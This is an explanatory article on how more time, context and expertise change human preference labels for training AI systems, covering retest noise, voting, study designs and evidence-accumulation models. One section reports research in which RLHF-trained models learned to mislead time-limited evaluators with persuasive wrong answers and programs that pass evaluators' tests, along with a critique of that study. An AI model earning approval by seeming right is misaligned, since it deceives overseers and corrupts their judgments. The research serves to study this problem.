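# How extra time, information and expertise change human preference labels for AI outputs

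## Preference labels and how a change in them is measured

A preference label is a person's recorded judgment that one AI output is better than another, or their grade for a single output. Companies and researchers who build AI systems collect these labels in large numbers to train models and to test which of two models people prefer. The people who give the labels, called raters, may be crowd workers, product users or specialists.

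In most labelling tasks, a rater reads a prompt (the question or instruction that a user typed) and two answers to it, then picks one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They saw two answers side by side and chose from five options, running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the data as a list of triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), which record the prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected, but not the rater's reasons or doubts.

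For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Some projects pay several people to judge each item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, required three to five independent raters per sample and drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

Nobody can grade every answer a model produces during training, so developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

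P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer scored one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one scored two points higher has an 88% chance. For each labelled pair, the training program computes the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's actual choice, then adjusts the network to raise that probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on the differences between these scores, or rewards, and cautions that the formula does not imply that human values really are a single number. Developers then train the language model itself to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from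 human feedback (RLHF).

A hurried label counts as much as a careful one in this calculation. Random errors do limited harm, because with enough data they shrink the gaps between scores without reversing their order. Errors in the same direction do more harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that raters may tend to reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If they do, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores.

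### Why a quick label may not be a settled one

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, logged 32 professional annotators as they compared pairs of chatbot answers in short conversations. The median label took 47 to 48 seconds of active work. The researchers later asked the annotators to replay each task and explain their choice aloud. These explanations took a median of 3.5 minutes for helpfulness judgments and 4.7 minutes for harmlessness judgments.

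Annotators take longer to compare outputs when the material is harder. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI estimated that each comparison of two summaries took a minute and a half, on top of two and a half minutes to read the passage.

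In forty-eight seconds, a rater can notice that an answer is rude or off topic but has no time to run the code, look up the cited source or redo the sum. The rater may therefore be choosing based on tone and layout, when the same person would have chosen based on correctness with another twenty minutes.

Some labels also don't reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out. They looked for the same behavior in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations. They examined 683 pairs of near-identical items in which the same person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. One rater gave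 a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Inattention could produce much the same pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and content of the item. This reasonably answers the concern about general carelessness, but a conscientious rater can still lose focus on a particular item, such as a greeting. They also concede that a rater can give the same labels each time without answering the question the researchers meant to ask, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

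Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a label as "a situated record of comparative judgment". They hypothesize that sustained stress shifts what raters reward, but present no new data. They also clearly state the usual assumption in RLHF that, for each pair of answers, there is one stable probability that one would be preferred to the other under some idealized process, and that actual labels scatter around it.

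The idealized verdict is the label a rater would give with ample time, all relevant information and sound reasoning. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they can only give real raters an aid and see how their labels change. An aid is anything extra, such as time, context, knowledge of later outcomes, training, AI assistance or discussion.

### Labels that change, labels that improve, raters who agree

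Extra time, information or expertise can change many labels, or make raters agree more, without making the labels more accurate. Studies often measure only one of these three effects (change, agreement or accuracy), and readers can easily mistake it for another.

In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants labelled social media material, saw an AI system's suggestions, and revised 16.15% of their labels on average. Their final labels still differed from the AI system's on 51.63% of items. The researchers had no independent standard of truth, so they could measure how many labels changed but not whether the changes made the labels more accurate.

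*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) shows that people can agree more with each other without being measurably more accurate. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI tool's readings from the start, and the others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Agreement was higher within the group that saw the readings from the start, at 0.55 against 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy was 91% against 90%, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. People who rely on the same assistant will agree with each other even where the assistant is wrong.

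To separate change from improvement, a study needs a reference answer, the answer it treats as correct when it scores labels for accuracy. With a two-way choice, a label that flips must go either from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which gives two measures:

flip rate = P(wrong to right) + P(right to wrong)

net accuracy gain = P(wrong to right) − P(right to wrong)

Take 100 labels, of which 70 are right. An aid corrects 12 of the wrong ones and spoils 8 of the right ones.

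| | Right with the aid | Wrong with the aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the aid | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Wrong without the aid | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

If 12 of 100 labels change from wrong to right and 8 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 4 points. Reporting only that 20% of labels changed would be consistent with any net result from a 20-point gain to a 20-point loss. The 4-point rise alone doesn't show that eight people gave up a correct label.

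An aid's effect on accuracy also depends on how accurate the raters were without it. The aid in the table corrects 40% of wrong labels and makes about 11% of right ones wrong. If raters already get 90 labels in 100 right, the same aid corrects 4 labels and makes about 10 wrong, so accuracy falls by about 6 points.

With three or more options, a label can also change from one wrong answer to another, which raises the flip rate but does not affect accuracy.

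### How often labels change with no aid at all

Raters change their minds even when they are given nothing new. Retest agreement is the share of labels that stay the same when a rater judges the same items again with no new aid. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small measurement of it, in which ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

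A toy model shows what such a figure can mean. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each judgment misses it independently with probability e. Two judgments match when both are right or both are wrong, so:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

The solution is e = 0.20 (the other root, 0.80, would make raters worse than chance). In this model, raters are right 80% of the time, and 32% of labels flip between sessions without any aid. Of every 100 labels, 16 change from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, so overall accuracy stays the same.

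The model is only an illustration, and several of its assumptions are shaky. Participants were saying which answer they themselves would rather receive, so there may be no "right" label. A move to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so some of the 24 changed labels may be changes to a tie. One value of e cannot fit both strong and weak preferences, since the same equation gives about 0.15 for "much better" and 0.29 for "slightly better". The sample is also small. With 75 comparisons, a conventional 95% interval around 68% runs from roughly 57% to 78%, which allows e to be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.31. The real uncertainty is wider still because only ten people supplied the data.

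Even so, measuring an aid's effect requires a control group. If a researcher gives raters an aid and finds three days later that 35% of labels have flipped, they learn almost nothing about the aid without a matching group that waited three days and got no aid. The net accuracy gain is more reliable than the flip rate because random changes of mind tend to cancel out, but it can still mislead if the researcher selects the items. In the toy model, 80% of labels already known to be wrong become correct on a second try with no aid, so testing an aid only on those labels would overstate its effect.

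Retest agreement also varies widely between tasks, so no single baseline suits every study. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rescored some of the pairs after a delay, with the order reversed. No repeat score differed from the original by more than one point, though this is a looser test than preferring the same response both times. Retest agreement on preference labels may well fall as models improve. Meta's raters reported more and more near-ties as the Llama 2 models got better, and near-ties are the labels that repeat least reliably.

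Researchers can also check a rater's consistency without a second session. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for cycles, in which a rater contradicts themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A on the same criterion.

### More raters as a rival to better-informed ones

If raters slip independently, a vote among them removes many of the slips. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

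0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6%. Five such raters reach 94.2%. This makes extra raters a competitor for the money that would pay for an aid. In the timings of He and colleagues, one label plus its spoken explanation took about as long as six labels without explanations. An aid that adds five minutes per label therefore has to do better than one quick judgment. It has to beat a vote of five or six.

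The comparison depends on whether errors are independent, and often they won't be. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that when something biases many judgments in the same direction, averaging reduces the scatter but leaves the bias. Suppose that all raters fall for the same confident falsehood on 20% of items and judge the rest correctly. A majority vote of three raters will be right 80% of the time, and so will a vote of three thousand. Errors caused by a missing fact are of this kind, so an aid that supplies the fact can correct errors that voting can't.

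For the same reason, pooled labels can be highly repeatable without being correct. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that carried advertisements in different places. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences in each half. The halves agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975, so another sample of similar raters would probably give the same overall ranking. These reliabilities don't measure whether the raters would still give that ranking after an hour's thought.

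### Study designs

The most direct design is to ask one rater twice in a single sitting, which psychologists call the judge–advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial, in which the participant reads a profile of a person, makes a prediction and states their confidence, then reads an AI system's prediction and explanation and answers again. By comparing the two answers, the researcher can see each time a participant changed their prediction and in which direction.

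The weakness is anchoring, the pull of an answer already given. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the radiologists who committed themselves first went on to change 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which is 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI tool. Yet the tool was more accurate than they were. Radiologists who saw its readings from the start accepted more of them, marking 71% of the findings it flagged as present, against 65% in the group that had committed first. So a tiny flip rate may reflect the order of events as much as any confidence in the first answer. (Early sight of the AI readings creates an anchor of its own, which helps or hurts according to whether the tool is right.)

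Anchoring also means that the control group, which gets no aid, has to go through the same procedure as the group with the aid. Raters who reconsider at once, with their first answer in front of them, will change few labels, while those who return after three days with their answers hidden may change a third.

Using separate groups of raters prevents a rater's first answer from anchoring a second. One group works with the aid, the other works without it, and the researcher compares their accuracy. But because each rater judges an item only once, the researcher can't see which labels the aid changed. An aid that corrects 12 labels and spoils 8 produces the same net gain as one that corrects 4 and spoils none. The groups also contain different people, whose working habits can vary widely. Fogliato and colleagues had 11 radiologists in one group and 8 in the other, and their average time per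 image ranged from little more than a minute to over six minutes.

Medical researchers often prefer a crossover, in which each reader judges every case both with and without the aid, with a long gap between. For *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, six readers judged half the cases with AI assistance and half without, waited a month, and then swapped the halves. This design compares each reader with themselves, and balancing the order keeps the effect of practice from being mistaken for a benefit of the aid. In the brain-scan study *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, all six radiologists worked unaided first and with AI output six weeks later, so any improvement could partly reflect having done the task before.

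A long gap between readings reintroduces retest noise, so a crossover study still needs a measure of how consistently readers repeat their own judgments. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports a kappa of 0.584 with the AI system and 0.573 without it, so readers were about equally consistent in both conditions.

Other studies compare labels from different kinds of raters, usually crowd workers and experts. A developer can use the results directly to decide whom to hire, but they are weaker evidence about the idealized verdict because no individual rater's label changes. Experts know more than crowd workers, but they may also differ in taste, pay, patience and understanding of the job, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of knowledge.

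### What reference answers rest on

An accuracy figure is only as reliable as the reference answers used to calculate it. The most reliable reference answers come from facts that do not depend on anyone's judgment of the item. In the lung screening study, the reference answer was whether the patient had cancer within two years of the scan. For AI outputs, a test suite can show whether code works, and a calculation can settle an arithmetic question.

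Expert opinion is the common substitute, but experts can disagree. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present when at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it. Those radiologists agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.44), partly because the researchers had picked difficult images. In that experiment, "91% accurate" means that a radiologist matched the majority of the earlier group 91% of the time. With such a standard, accuracy becomes harder to distinguish from agreement, since a rater can score better just by moving towards the consensus.

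Many preference labels lack even that substitute. Careful people will continue to differ on matters of taste, such as whether a chatbot should bring up a user's job when answering an unrelated question, or whether a poem is better plain or ornate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues against calling this "disagreement", because the word implies that the views cannot all be correct, when sometimes several are. Researchers can still measure flip rates, retest agreement and agreement between raters on such items, but they cannot compute a net accuracy gain. Each rater may have a different idealized verdict.

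In practice, nobody separates questions with a right answer from questions of taste in advance. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the three most similar ratings for each sample and left the sample out of reward-model training if even those three were far apart. The stated reason was that such a spread suggests either the task was too subjective or raters missed something important. More time or information might settle the label if raters missed something, but a question of taste has no right answer to find.

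## Giving raters more time

The simplest way to help raters is to give them more time with the same item. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* by having each person answer the same question three times as time passed. They collected about 25,000 human judgments to train a program to predict slow answers from fast ones.

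In the estimation task, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg) without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds to give a first answer, 60 more to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. In the political task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They had 30, 90 and 360 seconds for the same three steps and could search the web. Participants gave every answer as a probability and could stop early. None of the items they judged was an AI output.

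The estimation task produced 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the political task produced 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 statements. The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The researchers had tried paid crowd workers in a pilot, but struggled to find a payment scheme that discouraged people from answering 50% every time and from looking up the answers. Anyone who pays raters to spend longer on each label could have similar trouble, since a rater can wait out the extra time without thinking.

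Fast answers were often 50%, and moved towards 0% or 100% when people had more time. Confident fast answers were less likely to change. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

With preference labels, the same pattern would produce many changed labels but only a modest improvement. A rater who thinks either response is equally likely to be better, but has to choose one, will guess, and the guess will differ from their considered answer about half the time. Extra time replaces the guess with an opinion, but that opinion may be only slightly more reliable.

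The slow answers weren't very good either. Evans and colleagues scored each answer by its squared error, the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the judgments set aside for testing, slow answers scored 0.216 in the estimation task and 0.242 in the political task. (The figures come from a baseline that predicted the true answer every time, which makes its error equal to the participants' own.)

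The average slow answer did lean the right way. Let p be the probability that a participant gave to the truth. The same results put the average of (p − ½)² at 0.138 for estimation. Because (1 − p)² = ¼ − (p − ½) + (p − ½)², it follows that

average p = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.138 − 0.216 = 0.67

or 67%. The political task gives about 65%. People whose confidence matched their accuracy, and who strayed as far from 50% as these participants did, would have scored about 0.11. So by the last step many participants were much surer than they should have been.

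Participants had at most eight minutes, which is still short. Ought, the research organization that ran the project with Oxford, wrote that a slow judgment could take five hours of thought and research. Evans and colleagues concluded that they should have chosen tasks that needed more work and rewarded that work in small steps. They had also begun a third task, in which researchers rated how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work. Those ratings would have been the closest to preference labels, but too few volunteers took part.

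In the political task, people got a search engine as well as more time, so only the estimation task isolates the effect of time. Everyone gave a fast answer first, which may have anchored their later ones. No group answered three times without extra time, so some of the changes in answers may be ordinary retest noise.

### Time taken and time assigned

Labelling software can record how long each label took, but these records give conflicting evidence about the effect of time.

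For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurry except under the cursor, so the software could log which words each person read and for how long. Raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and went back and forth between the two answers more often, but raters who agreed were more likely to re-read a passage.

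These differences are small. Twenty-three milliseconds per word adds up to about six seconds over two answers of average length. The researchers measured agreement and had no reference answers, so the slower readers may have been no less accurate. Re-reading isn't necessarily a sign of care either. Raters re-read the answer they went on to choose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%, which could mean they were checking their choice or just reassuring themselves about it.

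In another study, slower answers were more accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people whether short news texts were true and whether a human or a machine had written them. Half of the 2,438 judgments took 34 seconds or less. These were correct about truth 67.3% of the time and about authorship 47.8% of the time, compared with 74.1% and 56.4% for the slower half. Loth and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because it doesn't account for each person contributing several judgments.

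Neither result shows what would happen if a developer gave raters more time. People slow down on hard items, which they also disagree on and get wrong more often. Suppose raters spend 30 seconds on easy items and get 90% right, and spend 90 seconds on hard items and get 65% right. An extra minute might raise accuracy by five points on both, but the slow labels in the logs would still be 25 points less accurate than the fast ones.

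Difficulty can therefore explain why the slower readers in de Langis and colleagues' study disagreed more, even if reading slowly helped them. In the news study, difficulty would tend to hide a benefit of time, so the true benefit could exceed seven points. But differences between people can make the benefit look larger than it is. Someone who clicks through without reading lands in the fast half and lowers its accuracy, and making that person wait 60 seconds wouldn't necessarily make them read.

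Raters work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest annotator would have had to read at over 550 words a minute, more than twice an ordinary reading speed, even with no time spent on the six ratings each pair required. The researchers kept this person's labels, partly because the pace was steady throughout. A steady pace is some evidence against fatigue, but it doesn't rule out skimming.

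*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that time was linked to accuracy when comparing annotators but not when comparing items. Its annotators checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They spent an average of 55 seconds both on the items they got right and on those they got wrong, but annotators who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate. These slower annotators fixed more of the wrong suggestions, though they also changed more of the right ones. The extra time may have helped them, or more careful people may take longer. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found no meaningful link between speed and agreement among three people who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana.

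Giving raters more time for each label also makes their sessions longer. In the study by Loth and colleagues, accuracy at spotting false news was 71.2% over a person's first ten judgments and 60.9% over judgments 21 to 30. The drop could be due to tiredness or to a change in who was still answering, since people made fewer than five judgments on average and only a minority can have reached the 21st.

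### A controlled comparison

An experimenter can avoid these problems by deciding who gets extra time. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) did this in *Fake news, fast and slow*, using actual headlines from social media, half of them false. They recruited 1,012 people online, and each judged whether 16 headlines were accurate.

One group judged every headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds, the average time people in an earlier test took to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while deciding. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and nothing to memorize. A second group judged each headline once, with no time limit.

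On the second answer, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The ratio of the odds of accepting a true headline to the odds of accepting a false one grew by a factor of about 1.4. Random changes of mind would probably have affected the true headlines too. The group that answered only once, without pressure, told true from false better than the other group had in its rushed first answers, which supports the same reading.

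The researchers were testing whether people use extra thought to defend what their political side already believes. If they do, second answers should have moved towards headlines that suited the participant's party. Participants did favour those headlines, but no more after thinking than before.

Anchoring on a first answer reduced the benefit of extra time. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had first answered in a rush ended up slightly worse at telling true from false than people who had answered only once. The result was the same in an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines. The lesson for developers is to give raters the extra time before they record an answer, instead of asking them to reconsider it afterward.

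The experiment is good evidence that thinking helps people reject false claims, but it put participants under a severe handicap. They had seven seconds and a memory task, whereas He and colleagues' annotators typically spent 48 seconds on a label. A headline is also a single sentence that most people can check against what they already know, while a chatbot answer may run to several hundred words on a subject the rater has never studied. The result shows that some thought is better than almost none, but not how much raters would gain from a fifth minute.

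### Why time can help or hurt

Psychologists often model a two-way choice as the accumulation of evidence. The rater's belief X starts at zero and drifts up or down as evidence comes in, with positive values favouring the correct answer. Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024), in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, write each small change in belief as

dX = μ dt + √(2D) dW

Here μ is the average pull of the evidence, D sets how noisy it is, and dW is a random step. If the rater has to stop at time t, X follows a normal distribution with mean μt and standard deviation √(2Dt). The rater is right when X is above zero, so

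accuracy after time t = Φ(m√t), where m = μ / √(2D)

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, and m is the average strength of the evidence for the correct answer, relative to its noise. With m = 0.5 and time in minutes, accuracy is 69% after one minute and 84% after four. If the output misleads the rater, so that m = −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 16% over the same period because the rater collects more evidence for the wrong answer.

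A bad first impression is a different problem from misleading evidence. Suppose the rater starts out leaning towards the wrong answer but the evidence points to the right one. Adding a starting bias b, measured in the same units, gives

accuracy = Φ(m√t + b/√t)

As raters take more time, the bias matters less and the evidence matters more. The table illustrates this with invented values, where b = −1 is the bad first impression.

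| | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound evidence, no starting bias | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| Sound evidence, bad first impression | 31% | 69% | 88% |
| Misleading evidence, no starting bias | 31% | 16% | 7% |

A rater with a bad first impression and a rater facing misleading evidence are equally inaccurate after one minute, but more time makes the first more accurate and the second less accurate. The main results fit the first pattern, since people knew enough to reject many of the false claims but needed a little time to use that knowledge.

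Agreement between raters also doesn't reveal whether the evidence is sound or misleading. Two unbiased raters facing sound evidence will match 57% of the time after one minute and 73% after four. If the evidence misleads them both, they will match just as often, but mostly on the wrong answer. Rising agreement as raters take more time is therefore weak evidence that they are approaching the idealized verdict.

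When the evidence is sound, the formula also predicts that one rater with more time will be more accurate than several quick ones. Three raters who each spend a minute reach a correct majority 77% of the time, and five do so 83% of the time, while one rater who spends four minutes is right 84% of the time. Voting loses information because a rater who is nearly certain counts the same as one who is guessing.

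That comparison assumes that raters keep gaining evidence at the same rate, which is often false. A rater who has read both answers twice and can't run the code has no new evidence to collect, so more time doesn't help. Some of the estimation questions in the study by Evans and colleagues must have been like this, since a person who doesn't know roughly how many people live in Moscow won't remember it with more time.

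Linn and colleagues modelled a large group of people who choose for themselves when to stop, each deciding once their belief reaches a fixed threshold. In the model, the first to decide are those who started closest to a threshold, and they choose whatever they were already leaning towards, while the last to decide choose as if they had started with no bias.

This is a mathematical result backed by simulations, with no human participants. It holds for very large groups whose members don't influence each other, and it assumes that the evidence points towards the truth. People who lose a bias can still be wrong: with the values Linn and colleagues use in their main examples, an unbiased person is right only 73% of the time.

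The theory helps explain why slower raters are more accurate in some timing records and less accurate in others. If raters differ mainly in their starting biases, the slow ones will be more accurate. But Linn and colleagues also cite earlier work on groups whose members have no starting bias and differ in the quality of their evidence. In those groups, the fastest deciders are the most accurate. Real raters differ in both ways, so a developer who keeps only the slowest labels could be selecting unbiased raters or ones with poor evidence.

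### When the output is built to win approval

Misleading evidence is more than a minor worry because developers train models on human approval, which a model can earn by being right or by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong outputs harder to catch within a time limit.

The experiments used two small language models of the time, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The 35 people who judged answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten who judged programs were students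 with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers compared evaluators' judgments of each model's outputs before and after RLHF. They trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built for the task and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. The error rate is the share of all judgments that contradicted the reference answer, and the last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

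| Task and reward | Time limit | Error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance, as the accumulation model predicts for an output that misleads people.

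The evaluators made more mistakes on outputs from after the training than on earlier ones, even though they didn't rush. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both sets of outputs. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the training questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the passage. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so almost the only way it can raise its score is to become more persuasive.

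Chandna and colleagues retrained a model on the questions with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original model's had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions this choice.

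The critique gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would cause an effect this large, although the critics accept that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead. They reran only one of the three settings. For the programs, they found a milder version of the problem, in which about a third of the task descriptions were cut off.

The critique did not include a repeat of the human study, and it gives no reason to doubt that the evaluators made mistakes. They had the whole passage, and the outputs they judged were wrong and persuasive, whatever the cause. The error rates are best read as a measure of how well people judge such outputs when they have little time, not of how often current models produce them.

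Wen and colleagues also did not vary the time limit, so they can't say how many of the errors more time would have removed. It might have removed many on the questions about passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and a person reading at an ordinary speed gets through about a fifth of that in three minutes. The reference answers came from people who read the same passages with no time limit. Evaluators who could finish reading would have had the evidence to reject an invented quotation.

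Errors in the programs are harder to catch with extra time. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote, and they were so tangled that evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. Another ten minutes of similar tests would have produced more passes and made the evaluator more confident in a program that doesn't work. To catch the error, the evaluator would have needed a different kind of test, or someone to point out the line that fails.

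## Giving raters more context

More time can't help a rater who lacks the information needed to judge the output. That information is often missing from the item being rated, such as who asked the question, what they said earlier or what the rest of the document contains.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), by Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, uses the example prompt "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose answer A lists benefits such as alertness and antioxidants, while answer B opens with a warning about caffeine and blood pressure. A healthy student has good reason to prefer A, and a person with hypertension has good reason to prefer B. A rater who knows nothing about the user has to imagine one, so two careful raters can give opposite labels without either making a mistake.

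The coffee question is underspecified because the better answer depends on a fact the rater doesn't have. If the rater knows that the user has hypertension and still picks A because it reads better, the question is no longer underspecified and the label is a mistake. Researching caffeine might prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't tell a rater whether the user has hypertension.

Some invented numbers show how the two problems combine. Suppose that 60% of the people who type the prompt are healthy and 40% have hypertension. Each rater imagines one of these users, with the same odds, and picks the better answer for that user 80% of the time. The chance that a rater chooses A is then

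0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

and two raters match 0.56² + 0.44² = 51% of the time. If a researcher tells both raters who asked, they match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Accuracy for the actual user rises from 51% to 80%. Yet the raters are no better at judging answers than before, since they were already right 80% of the time about the user they had in mind.

If many raters voted without context, the majority would choose A, which is the wrong answer for everyone with hypertension. A reward model trained on the same labels would score A slightly higher than B, by 0.24 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the user were stated, the gap would be 1.39 points, in favour of B for the user with hypertension and A for the other user.

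*Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists underspecified prompts among the causes of disagreement in real preference data, in cases where each answer suits a different valid reading of the prompt. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) cites agreement as low as about 65% on two-way choices, and proposes stating the context explicitly instead of leaving each rater to assume one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes and unclear instructions from disagreement that arises because raters draw on their own beliefs, which no fact about the user would settle.

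### Telling raters who asked

Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when raters learn more about the user. They started with 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing language models. Three language models all classified 1,881 of these queries as needing more context.

The researchers had language models write follow-up questions, each with a list of possible answers. For the coffee query, a follow-up might be whether the user has hypertension. For a Swiss holiday itinerary, the follow-ups covered budget, activities and travelling companions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models marked as important, about nine per query, and had GPT-4o choose a consistent set of answers. The users were imaginary, but 251 people who checked a sample judged about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

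Human raters then compared answers from three pairs of 2024 models under three conditions. In the first, neither the raters nor the models had the context; in the second, only the raters had it; and in the third, the models also had it when they wrote their answers. Three raters judged the answers to each of 100 queries for every pair and condition, which gave 2,700 judgments.

Agreement rose by 3 to 5 points when only the raters had context, and by 3 to 9 points when the models had it too. Only one of these six gains was statistically significant. Agreement here is the share of judgments that match the majority for their item, which is high even when people choose at random. Three people choosing at random would score 63% if they picked A, B and "tie" equally often, and 75% if they never picked a tie. The raters without context scored between 66% and 71%, so they may have agreed little more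 than they would by chance.

The next table gives the share of queries each model won by majority vote, with ties making up the rest.

| Models compared | No context | Raters have context | Raters and models have context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

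Malaviya and colleagues report that context can reverse the ranking of two models. With human raters, this happened only when the models had also seen the context, so the raters were judging different answers. When only the raters had context, the ranking stayed the same in all three pairs of models. Language models acting as judges, however, reversed all three rankings when only they had context, though one pair had been nearly tied.

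With context, raters and model judges also cited surface features, such as style and length, 5 to 7 points less often as reasons for their choices. The procedure may explain part of this shift, because human raters with context had to mark whether each answer met each of the user's requirements before choosing. They could then cite those requirements as a reason, which the researchers counted as a judgment about content. The checklist may also have raised agreement by making raters consider the same requirements.

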